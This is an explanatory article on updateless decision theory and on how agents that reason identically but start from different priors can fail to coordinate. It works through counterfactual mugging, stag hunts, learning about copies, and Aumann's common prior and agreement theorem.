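# Coordination between updateless agents with different priors

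## What are updateless agents, priors and stag hunts?

An updateless agent decides, before seeing any evidence, how it will respond to every piece of evidence it might receive, and then keeps to that plan. Philosophers and AI researchers became interested in such agents because they do better than ordinary ones when others can predict their behaviour. Coordination between two of them is harder because each plans using the probabilities it started with. If those differ, their plans may be incompatible, even though both agents reason the same way and want the same outcome. The problem draws on decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

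### Priors, policies and expected utility

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before considering the evidence at issue. For example, someone might go to bed with a prior of 30% that it will rain the next day, and dark clouds in the morning would then be evidence. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option that gains 10 utility with probability 0.3 and loses 2 with probability 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6.

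A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. For example, "take the umbrella if it is cloudy, and leave it if it is clear" is a policy. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies.

An updating agent revises its probabilities on the evidence and then chooses the best action under the revised probabilities. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, whatever it later observes. Despite its name, an updateless agent does react to what it sees. The umbrella policy, for example, treats cloudy and clear mornings differently. But the agent always judges the policy by the same probabilities. Being updateless often makes no difference to behaviour, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) noted in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, because the best policy is usually the one that an updating agent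 would have followed anyway.

### Counterfactual mugging

The two kinds of agent choose differently in a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $1,000 if so. (Nesov's version swaps the sides of the coin and has a prize of $10,000.) The agent knows the rules, trusts the predictor and will never play again.

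Only one situation calls for a choice, the one where the coin has landed heads and the predictor is asking for money. So there are two policies, and before the toss they are worth:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows that the coin has landed heads and that it will never receive the $1,000. An updating agent that sees heads raises its probability of heads to 1. It then gives no weight to what would have happened on tails, so paying costs it $100 for no gain, and it refuses. The predictor can foresee this refusal, so the updating agent gets nothing when the coin lands tails either.

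Agents who follow either standard theory of rational choice, causal or evidential decision theory, refuse to pay. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory rates it by how good it would be to learn that the act was done. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the same agents would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them before the toss, so they want to be bound in advance to a payment they would later refuse to make.

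The case for refusing to pay is that the coin has already landed, so the $100 buys nothing in the actual world. Soares and Fallenstein defend updatelessness by observing that an agent which selects policies gives up no options, since it can always pick the policy of acting on its updated beliefs, whereas an agent which always updates cannot imitate every policy. That is a good argument for selecting policies, but whether paying is the better policy depends on the prior. With a prior of 95% on heads, the paying policy would be worth 0.95 × (−$100) + 0.05 × $1,000 = −$45, and an updateless agent would refuse. The two policies break even at a prior of 10/11 on heads, about 91%. An agent with a poor prior can thus commit itself to a poor policy. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a review of research on the subject, lists this among the theory's practical difficulties, because the agent may know too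 little at the start to choose well or to foresee what might happen.

### The updateless rule and its origins

In symbols, write π for a policy, o for an outcome, P for the prior and U for utility. The updateless agent chooses the policy π that maximises

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and P(o | π) is the prior probability that o would come about if the agent followed π. An updating agent that has observed x chooses instead the action a that maximises Σₒ P(o | x, a) × U(o).

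The two rules often agree. They do so when what the agent does after one observation affects only what happens after that observation, and the policy has no influence on which observation comes. The updateless sum then splits into separate pieces, one for each observation, and the agent maximizes the total by maximizing each piece, which is the same as updating. In counterfactual mugging the sum does not split, because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. Heads and tails are linked branches, which are possible courses of events where the payoff in one depends on what the agent would do in another.

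Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed the rule. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's first post on the idea to 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's thought experiment, and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" came later. Soares and Fallenstein cite the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for choosing whole policies in 1994, as a precursor. They also mention a decision procedure similar to Dai's that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010.

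*Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally sets out both versions of Dai's theory. In the first, an agent that receives an input looks for the best single output for that input, rather than the best policy, without revising its prior. Dai had assumed that choosing each action correctly would make the whole strategy correct, but then found an apparent counterexample and proposed a fix in a post titled *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The revised agent sets its input aside, finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and then looks up the output for the input it received.

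A small puzzle shows the difference. Someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to name the letter A or B without communicating. They win a prize if the letters differ. If each copy looks for the best answer to its own number, it finds that this depends on what the other copy will say, and they may well both say A. If both search through policies instead, they find two that win: "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2" and the reverse. Since they run the same search, they break the tie the same way and name different letters.

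*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* describes the old fault in terms of game theory. The versions of an agent in different situations are like players who all want exactly the same thing. Even such players can end up in a Nash equilibrium (a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone) that is worse than another available combination. Choosing one policy for all of them at the start avoids this. This rule defines the ideal choice, but it would take too much computation to run as written. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, the number of policies already has more than 300 digits.

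Functional decision theory is closely related to Dai's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent that treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. The agent reasons as if anything else that depends on the same function, such as a twin's choice or an accurate prediction, would change along with that output. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), call the theory a generalisation of Dai's. The equations in the 2017 paper compare actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the difference matters in certain dilemmas with several agents. They also concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about a fixed function giving an output that it does not give. The term P(o | π) has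 the same problem.

### The stag hunt

Counterfactual mugging has one player and a predictor. The simplest setting for two agents who need each other is the stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a deer if everyone stays at their post, but any of them may be tempted away by a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave the two-player game these payoffs, with the first number in each cell going to the agent and the second to the partner:

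| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who make progress only if both row. Each man does worst if he rows alone.

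The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice. Either both hunt stag or both hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag, stag is best (4 against 3), and if the partner hunts hare, hare is best (3 against 0). In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The only reason to hunt hare in a stag hunt is doubt that the partner will hunt stag.

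Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag, and assume for now that p does not depend on the agent's own choice. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p, and hunting hare always gives 3, so stag is at least as good when 4p ≥ 3, or p ≥ 0.75. An agent who is 70% sure that the partner will hunt stag expects 2.8 from stag and should hunt hare, although both would be better off if they both hunted stag.

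Game theorists call mutual stag payoff-dominant because it is the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone. They call mutual hare risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two players and two actions means that hare is the best choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. At p = 0.5, stag yields an average of 2 and hare yields 3. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* credits John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with developing the idea of risk dominance, and gives a stag hunt with payoffs of 5 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare. The threshold in that game is 3/5, or 60%, so hare is still risk-dominant.

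In general, when a lone stag hunter gets nothing, the threshold is the value of a hare divided by the value of a share in the stag. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) sets the share at 1 and the hare at *a*, so the threshold is *a*, and hunting stag is risk-dominant only when *a* is less than 1/2. In a large population where the more successful strategy spreads, the threshold is also the proportion of stag hunters above which stag hunting takes over. With Skyrms's payoffs, the population moves towards all stag if more than 75% hunt stag at the start, and towards all hare if fewer do.

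Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach mutual stag but need "a measure of trust" to do so. Skyrms adds that standard game theory has little to offer on where that trust would come from. To move from hare to stag, each hunter must change its beliefs about the other, and the theory does not explain how or why that would happen.

### Two exact copies

Two hunters don't need to trust each other if they are exact copies, meaning that they run the same deterministic decision procedure from the same prior, with the same utilities, and nothing in their positions distinguishes them. Neither observes anything before choosing, so a policy here is just an action. Identical procedures with identical inputs give identical outputs, so the two cells of the table in which one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare cannot occur. An agent that knows this only has to compare both hunting stag, which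 gives each 4, with both hunting hare, which gives each 3, so it chooses stag.

The 75% threshold still applies, but p is no longer a fixed number that the agent must guess. It is 1 if the agent hunts stag and 0 if it hunts hare. An agent that reasons only about what its own act causes would still treat p as fixed. If it started from p = 0.6, it would hunt hare, and so would its copy.

The match doesn't have to be perfect either. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. With a partner like that, hunting stag is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is still better than the 3 from hunting hare. With these payoffs, stag is at least as good as hare if the chance that the partner matches a choice of stag is at least 75%.

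Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, extend the argument well beyond copies. They argue that any two equally rational players in a symmetric game should expect to adopt the same strategy, because they face the same situation with the same information and abilities. That strategy can be random. If each player independently hunts stag with probability q, their formula gives each an expected payoff of 4q² − 3q + 3 in Skyrms's game. This is 3 at q = 0, dips below 3 for small q, and peaks at 4 when q = 1, so both should hunt stag for certain.

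The game theorist Ken Binmore has objected that earlier arguments of this type only allow outcomes in which both players do the same thing, which turns two separate decisions into a collective one. Sasidevan and Sinha answer that players who randomise can still end up doing different things. The objection has little force for exact deterministic copies, because they can't act differently. It is stronger when the players are both rational but not copies. One might be 80% confident that the other will hunt stag, and the other only 60%. Given the payoffs of the stag hunt, the first should then hunt stag and the second hare, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Game theorists usually limit such differences by assuming a common prior, a single probability distribution that each player updates on their own information. Exact copies have the same prior by construction, so they don't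 need a separate assumption.

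## How can identical reasoning from different priors lead to incompatible policies?

Exact copies can coordinate because they run the same procedure on the same inputs. For an updateless agent, the prior is one of those inputs. Suppose agents A and B have the same utilities and both use a procedure F, which takes a prior and returns the policy with the highest expected utility under it. If their priors are P_A and P_B, A follows the policy F(P_A) and B follows F(P_B). These policies are the same if the priors are equal, but sharing a procedure doesn't guarantee compatible policies when the priors differ. For example, two people who both take an umbrella whenever they think rain is at least 40% likely reason in the same way, but if one puts the chance at 30% and the other at 50%, only the second will carry an umbrella.

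Choosing differently about umbrellas does no harm, because neither person's comfort depends on what the other carries. In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes after the stag while the other hunts hare can end up with nothing. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post on LessWrong, raises the same worry that updateless agents with different beliefs "might play very different policies, and miscoordinate".

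Different priors can also lead to the same policy. In a stag hunt where the players observe nothing beforehand, there are only two policies, stag and hare, so F must return the same one for many priors. The agents' policies are incompatible when F returns stag for one agent's prior and hare for the other's.

### What one agent's choice reveals about the other's

Functional decision theory lets an agent treat an exact copy's choice as changing along with its own. But if A and B run the same decision procedure F on different priors, A's decision determines only F's output for P_A, and F's output for P_B is a separate mathematical fact.

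A's and B's choices may still be closely connected even though their priors differ. If the priors are similar and neither is near the point where the best policy changes, A can infer B's choice from its own almost as safely as it could with an exact copy. But A may not know B's prior. It must then assign a probability to B's choice matching its own, and that probability is also part of A's prior, so A and B can disagree about how alike they are.

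The solution to the puzzle of the numbered copies may not work for A and B, because their priors affect how they compare mappings. The copies also received different inputs, the numbers 1 and 2, and they coordinated by searching for the best complete mapping from numbers to letters. A copy doesn't need its number to compare mappings, so it can run the same search as the other copy and then look up its own letter. A and B could similarly search for the best mapping from priors to actions, such as "hunt stag, whatever your prior", but they need their priors to calculate expected utility. A would score each mapping with P_A and B with P_B, so the two searches might pick different mappings. To run the same search, they would need a single prior that both accept, and agreeing on one is a further coordination problem.

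### A stag hunt between similar agents

Suppose that A and B play Skyrms's stag hunt, in which mutual stag gives each hunter 4, hare always gives 3, and hunting stag alone gives 0. Each knows that the other reasons in a similar way, but not how similar. Each assigns probability c to the hypothesis that the other's choice will match its own, whatever that choice is. If the hypothesis is false, it expects the other to hunt stag with probability 0.25. Hunting stag is then worth

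4 × (c + 0.25 × (1 − c)) = 1 + 3c

Hare is worth 3, so stag is at least as good when c is 2/3 or more.

Now let c be 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, with everything else the same:

| | c | Chance of company if it hunts stag | Value of stag | Value of hare | Choice | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 92.5% | 3.7 | 3 | Stag | 0 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 62.5% | 2.5 | 3 | Hare | 3 |

A hunts stag alone and gets nothing. Both agents applied the same formula correctly, and both would have preferred to hunt stag together.

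A was overconfident about this particular partner, but the right level of confidence varies with the partner, because whether two choices match depends on both agents' values of c. If both had started from 0.9, both would have hunted stag, and their confidence would have been justified. If both had started from 0.5, both would have hunted hare and missed the better outcome, because each doubted that their choices would match even though they would have.

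### Two agents and one coin

In the stag hunt, A and B disagreed about each other. They can also fail to coordinate because they disagree about something else, as in a two-player version of counterfactual mugging. The predictor asks both agents for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, each gets $1,000, but only if both would have paid on heads. The agents have different priors about the coin's bias.

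Let p be an agent's prior probability of tails, and q its probability that the partner's policy is to pay, given that its own policy is to pay. Refusing is worth $0. Paying is worth

1,000 × p × q − 100 × (1 − p)

dollars, so it is at least as good as refusing when q is at least 100(1 − p)/(1,000p). The expected payoffs for three priors are:

| Prior on tails | Both pay | Agent pays, partner refuses | Agent refuses | Confidence in partner needed to pay |
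|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | $450 | −$50 | $0 | 10% |
| **0.1** | $10 | −$90 | $0 | 90% |
| **0.05** | −$45 | −$95 | $0 | Out of reach |

With a prior of 0.5 on tails, the agent faces an easy stag hunt. Paying corresponds to hunting stag, and a 10% chance that the partner will also pay is enough to justify it. With a prior of 0.1, the game is still a stag hunt but much riskier than Skyrms's, since the agent stands to gain $10 if the partner pays and lose $90 if not. With a prior of 0.05, it is no longer a stag hunt. Refusing is then dominant, or better whatever the partner does, and the agent prefers both refusing to both paying. The change occurs at a prior of 1/11, the same break-even point as in the one-player version.

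Which game the agents are in depends on their priors as well as on the rules and the dollar amounts. Suppose that A's prior on tails is 0.5 and B's is 0.05. A pays if it gives B even a 10% chance of paying. B refuses even if it is certain that A will pay. If the coin lands heads, A loses $100. If it lands tails, neither agent gets anything, because B would have refused. More trust in A would not change B's decision, so B would need some other inducement, such as a side payment from A.

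Updating agents would both refuse after seeing heads, so their actions would match. They would forgo the $1,000 on tails, but neither would pay in vain. The updateless agents have also seen heads and agree on the result, but A still pays $100 and B still refuses, because each follows a policy it judged by its prior. Updateless agents can therefore agree about everything that has happened and still act on their original disagreement.

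### When the agents know that they differ

In the stag hunt above, A hunts stag alone because it doesn't realise how doubtful B is. If A had known that B's value of c was 0.5, it could have used the formula to predict that B would hunt hare, and done the same. A would then have got 3 instead of 0, while B would have got 3 either way.

Agents can also do worse because they know that their priors differ. Suppose that neither agent knows of the difference, and that c is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. Both values are above 2/3, so both agents hunt stag and get 4. Now suppose each agent knows from the start that the other's prior is different, but not how. This makes each less sure that their choices will match, so c is only 0.6 for both. Stag is then worth 2.8, so both hunt hare and get 3 instead of 4.

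| | A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrecognised difference, c = 0.9 and 0.5** | Stag | Hare | 0, 3 |
| **Unrecognised difference, c = 0.9 and 0.7** | Stag | Stag | 4, 4 |
| **Recognised difference, c = 0.6 for both** | Hare | Hare | 3, 3 |

When both agents play safe by hunting hare, the failure is milder because neither ends up with nothing. It is also harder to correct, because each agent correctly predicts the other's choice and so has no reason to think it made a mistake.

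More detailed knowledge doesn't always solve the problem either. If each agent knew exactly how the other would choose, neither would hunt stag alone. But each agent's choice depends on its prediction of the other's, and the predictions are self-consistent whether both agents expect stag or both expect hare. These are the two equilibria of the stag hunt, and the agents still need a reason to expect one rather than the other.

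Doubts about each other's beliefs can prevent coordination even when joint action is better under both priors. In the two-player mugging, let A's prior on tails be 0.5 and B's be 0.1. Both would gain from a policy of paying together, A by $450 and B by $10. A knows that B thinks tails unlikely, but not how unlikely. If A is more than 90% sure that B's prior is below 1/11, which would make refusing dominant for B, A will refuse. Because B thinks tails unlikely, it will pay only if it is at least 90% sure that A will. So if B thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A will refuse for this reason, B refuses too, even though its actual prior is above 1/11.

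### Agents that don't know they are copies

These examples took the value of c as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that start with a probability of this kind and revise it as they interact. In standard models, an agent predicts its environment and treats its own policy as separate. The agents in this paper are "embedded", meaning that they treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Each hypothesis such an agent considers describes a whole universe, including its own behaviour and that of any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learns from both.

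An embedded agent's own action can therefore be evidence about what another agent is doing at the same moment. When it considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which an agent like itself cooperates, and in some of those the other agent is similar and cooperates too. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues leave aside functional decision theory and a version of evidential decision theory that evaluates whole policies, because both are hard to formalise in their setting. Because their agents update, the results don't apply directly to updateless agents, but they show how much can depend on a prior belief about similarity.

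The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to cooperate now for a later reward. Each agent assigns a prior weight α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy with exactly the same policy. The remaining 1 − α goes to the hypothesis that the other's policy is drawn independently from a fixed distribution of deterministic policies. The agents are in fact identical, but they don't know it at the start.

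Let s be the probability an agent currently assigns to the copy hypothesis. If the other agent is a copy, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the agent gains 1 by cooperating. If the other agent is an independent draw that cooperates with probability r, cooperating yields 2r and defecting yields 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, so the agent loses 1 by cooperating. The expected advantage of cooperating is s − (1 − s), which is positive when s is above 1/2.

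In the first round s equals α. After that, the agent learns from the record of play. A copy always makes the same move as the agent, while an independently drawn policy might have made a different one. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would have made the moves seen so far. After a run of matching moves, Bayes' rule gives

s = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

and s is above 1/2 when α is greater than m/(1 + m). Each further match can only lower m or leave it unchanged, so the weight needed for cooperation tends to fall over time.

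Two identical agents with a low α therefore begin by defecting against each other. As the matching defections add up, they become more confident that they are copies. If α is high enough, they eventually both start cooperating in the same round and never stop. Otherwise, they defect for ever. Meulemans and colleagues show that the threshold for α is m∞/(1 + m∞), where m∞ is the probability that a randomly drawn policy keeps defecting for ever against a defector.

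To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a quarter of the distribution's weight is on policies that always defect against a defector, and that in each round, half of the other policies that have not yet begun to cooperate do so.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | α must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.26 |
| In the limit | 0.25 | 0.20 |

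Two agents with an α of 0.6 cooperate from the first round. Two with an α of 0.28 defect for the first three rounds and cooperate after that. Two with an α of 0.15 never cooperate.

### Unequal weights on being copies

The example gives both agents the same α, but different values in the same formulas lead to a much worse result. Let α be 0.6 for A and 0.28 for B. In the first round A cooperates and B defects, so A gets 0 and B gets 3. Identical deterministic policies would have produced the same move, so both agents rule out the copy hypothesis. Defecting is then better in every round, and they both defect forever. Yet each α is high enough for lasting cooperation between exact copies. Two copies of A would cooperate from the first round, and two copies of B from the fourth.

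In this example, agents can cooperate without having equal weights, as long as they start in the same round. Agents with an α of 0.6 and 0.9 both cooperate at once, and agents with an α of 0.27 and 0.29 both wait three rounds. A single mismatch prevents cooperation because the agents consider only whether they are identical, not whether they are similar. Agents whose priors also allowed for similar partners could still cooperate after one mismatch. The agents in this example also ignore the future, so they have no reason to be patient with a partner who might cooperate later.

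The paper's general theorems also give a stronger result for agents with a common starting point. Meulemans and colleagues assume that each agent's prior gives some weight to the universe it is actually in, and consider repeated games in which all players can see every move. Under some technical conditions, the agents then approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the moves players actually make, though they can still be wrong about moves nobody makes. For example, two agents may settle into mutual defection, each correctly expecting the other to defect and each sure that cooperation would not have been reciprocated.

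The paper proves that when agents have the same prior over universes, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents use the same method for judging what would have happened if they had acted differently. It also shows that the weaker kind of equilibrium allows patterns of play that no embedded equilibrium produces. Learning can therefore make the agents' predictions of each other's moves agree without making them agree on what untried moves would have led to.

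### Does simplicity settle the matter?

If there were one correct value of α, reasonable agents might all adopt it. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high value on grounds of simplicity. Describing a universe with two different agents requires a description of each, but if the agents are identical, one description and an instruction to use it twice are enough. When the agents are complex, this roughly halves the description length. A prior that favours short descriptions will therefore favour universes with identical agents, and they argue that this should lead identical agents to cooperate.

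The argument is a good reason not to set α at zero, but it doesn't determine a value. A pair of copies is far more probable than any particular pair of complex, different agents, but there are many more ways for two agents to differ than to be the same, and 1 − α is the combined weight of all of them. In the example's prior, the weights of the possible policies add up to 1 under either hypothesis, so the policies' lengths don't affect α. It depends only on how many bits it takes to state each hypothesis, "two copies" or "two separate draws". Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If the two statements are equally long, α is 1/2. If "two copies" takes three bits more, α is 1/9, which is too low for cooperation in the table above. If it takes one bit less, α is 2/3, and the agents cooperate at once.

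The number of bits a statement takes depends on the language it is written in. In the formal theory, that language is a reference machine, an idealised computer used to measure the length of programs. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine is arbitrary. They prove that for any such machine, an agent's policy and its environment are related under the simplicity prior, and that for some pairs the relation is as strong as one likes. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight the prior gives to a particular partner being a copy. Two agents could both prefer simple hypotheses but measure simplicity on different machines, and so have values of α on opposite sides of the line.

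The paper's measure of similarity depends on the prior in the same way. It divides the prior probability of a policy and an environment occurring together by the product of their separate probabilities, then takes the logarithm. Here the environment is the other player. If the fixed distribution gives a policy a weight of 0.1, two players with independent policies would both have it with probability 0.01. An agent with an α of 0.6 puts that probability at 0.064, or 6.4 times as high, while an agent with an α of 0.28 puts it at 0.035, or 3.5 times as high, so the two agents assign different degrees of similarity to the same pair of policies.

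Meulemans and colleagues mention some less abstract reasons to expect similarity. AI systems may share a base model, organisms may share genes, and agents may arrive independently at the same solution to a problem. Evidence of a shared origin could justify a high α for both agents, but it would not necessarily show that their priors were the same. Two systems with the same decision procedure but different priors can still choose incompatible policies.

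### Predicting an agent that is predicting you

To choose well, A has to predict B, who is predicting A, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress by giving their ideal agents access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer could answer. Its predictions of what agents will do already account for those agents consulting it, so the predictions are consistent from the outset.

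The authors use two kinds of oracle. Their own, the reflective universal inductor, has a particular prior built in, so all the agents that use it have the same prior. An older kind, the reflective oracle, allows agents to have different priors, so a difference in priors doesn't by itself rule out consistent mutual prediction. But the agents must still all consult the same reflective oracle. The authors list this as a limitation and would like to find methods that need no such shared component. Even consistent prediction would not be enough for mutual stag, since two hunters who each expect the other to hunt hare are also predicting each other correctly.

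### Gradual losses

A stag hunt has only two actions, so a small change in a prior can make the difference between full cooperation and none. Where agents can choose how much to cooperate, the loss of cooperation may be gradual. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents in distant parts of the universe that can never interact. They have different goals, and each would benefit if the others gave some weight to its goals. If an agent helps the others, that is evidence that agents who reason similarly are helping too.

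Treutlein groups agents into types by their values and circumstances. In an example with two types, each agent divides its resources between its own type's goals and the other's. The benefits of cooperation are greatest when agents think any other agent is equally likely to be of either type. They shrink as agents assign a lower probability to others being of the other type, and vanish when that probability reaches zero. How fast they shrink depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. If utility grows with the square root of resources, the benefits fall roughly with the square of that probability. With logarithmic utility, they fall more slowly. An agent's doubts about whether others reason similarly enough to cooperate can be modeled the same way, as a lower probability of meeting a suitable partner.

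Treutlein observes that, in general, "different beliefs can put a tax on trade". In this model, however, the agents' beliefs differ only because each agent knows its own type. Before taking that into account, they all have the same prior. Treutlein describes relaxing this assumption as an important area for future work.

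## Why does game theory assume a common prior, and is the assumption justified?

The agents in Treutlein's model start from the same prior, and their beliefs differ only because each learns its own type. Game theorists have built models this way since 1967, when John Harsanyi published a method for analysing games whose players are unsure about one another. If rationality required everyone to start from the same prior, different priors could never prevent two rational updateless agents from coordinating. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this.

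### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose either of two hunters may wake up ill, and an ill hunter always hunts hare. A hunter who wakes up well has to estimate how likely the other is to be well too. The other's choice depends on a similar estimate, so the first hunter also needs a belief about that estimate, a belief about what the other believes about that belief, and so on without end.

Harsanyi replaced this endless list with types. A player's type covers everything that the player privately knows. Chance draws a type for each player from a known distribution, and each player sees only their own. For the hunters, the distribution might be:

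| | B is well | B is ill |
|---|---|---|
| **A is well** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **A is ill** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If A is well, the chance that B is well is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A also knows that B would put the chance of A being well at 0.8 if B is well and at 0.2 if B is ill. So A expects B's estimate to be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. Beliefs at every further level follow from the same four numbers. With Skyrms's payoffs, 0.8 is above the 75% threshold, so there is an equilibrium in which each hunter hunts stag when well.

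The types would stop the regress even if each hunter had a different table. If B's table had 0.3 in the two matching cells and 0.2 in the others, a well B would be only 60% confident that A was well, and A could work this out from B's table. As Hédoin (2016) describes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, using a single table has the further advantage of turning the situation into an ordinary game that opens with a random move by "Nature", which theorists already know how to analyse. Nobody has to believe that this move took place, and Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls it a metaphor.

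The game theorist Robert Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defines the assumption precisely. A model has a finite set of states, each of which settles everything the players might be unsure about, including what they will do. Player i has a prior pᵢ over the states and a partition, which divides the states into cells that i cannot tell apart. If the true state is in cell C, player i learns only that, and assigns an event E the updated probability, or posterior,

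pᵢ(E | C) = pᵢ(E ∩ C) / pᵢ(C)

The common prior assumption is that all players have the same prior, so p₁ = p₂ = … = pₙ. Players may still have different posteriors, but only because they have different information.

Aumann adds that each player must first look at the game as an outsider would, and consider even the signals it knows it did not receive, because the other players don't know that it didn't receive them. An updateless agent plans in much the same way, but Aumann's players then update on the signal they did receive. In an ordinary game of this kind, if the other players' policies are fixed, both methods lead to the same actions because there are no linked branches.

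### The agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved the best-known consequence of a common prior in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither has revealed it.

The proof defines common knowledge in terms of cells. We build a set P by starting with A's cell at the true state, adding every cell of B's that overlaps it, then every cell of A's that overlaps the enlarged set, and so on until the set stops growing. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state in P.

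Let p be the common prior, and suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior for E is a and B's is b. P consists of whole cells of A's partition, and A's posterior is a in all of them. For each such cell C, therefore,

p(E ∩ C) = a × p(C)

Adding these equations over all of A's cells in P gives p(E ∩ P) = a × p(P), so a = p(E | P). P also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same steps give b = p(E | P), and therefore a = b.

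Aumann uses a small example to show that two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Both consider four states equally likely, and E is true in states 1 and 4. A can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and B can tell only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, A's posterior for E is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. B knows A's posterior because it would be 1/2 whichever pair A observed. A knows B's because A has ruled out state 4, the only state in which it would be different. But B thinks the state might be 3, in which case A would not know whether B's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The posteriors are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

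If they start announcing their posteriors, the difference disappears. When B announces 1/3, both can rule out state 4. In state 3, A would now be certain that E was false, so when A repeats 1/2, B can rule out state 3 too. Both are left with states 1 and 2 and a posterior of 1/2.

Agreement doesn't have to bring people closer to the truth. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in their survey *Agreeing to Disagree*, describe two scientists who both start 75% confident in a false hypothesis. After running different experiments, one is 86% confident and the other 71%. They exchange estimates until they agree on 78%, which is further from the truth than their initial 75%.

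The survey also covers a version of the theorem for people who follow the same decision procedure. Two detectives trained at the same police school work on a case separately. If it becomes common knowledge whom each will arrest, they must arrest the same person. This requires that if a detective would take the same action whichever of several possibilities were true, they also take it when they know only that one of them is true. Bonanno and Nehring report a counterexample by Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum in which the procedure trivially meets this condition, yet one detective plans an arrest and the other does not. Even where the result holds, it doesn't apply to agents who share a procedure but not a prior. The detectives' procedure goes directly from evidence to action, so two agents whose different priors lead them to act differently on the same evidence don't follow the same procedure in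 this sense.

### Disagreement in practice

People often disagree in public, which Aumann's agreement theorem seems to rule out if they share a prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, considers this perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. Financial markets raise a similar problem. If two people share a prior and it is common knowledge that both expect to profit, they cannot trade purely because they have different information. An offer to bet on a share price is evidence about what the other side knows. Yet, as Hédoin observes, people do trade financial assets because they disagree about what those assets are worth.

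Aumann anticipated the objection, noting that people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic biases, and so may not treat each other's posteriors as the correct response to the evidence.

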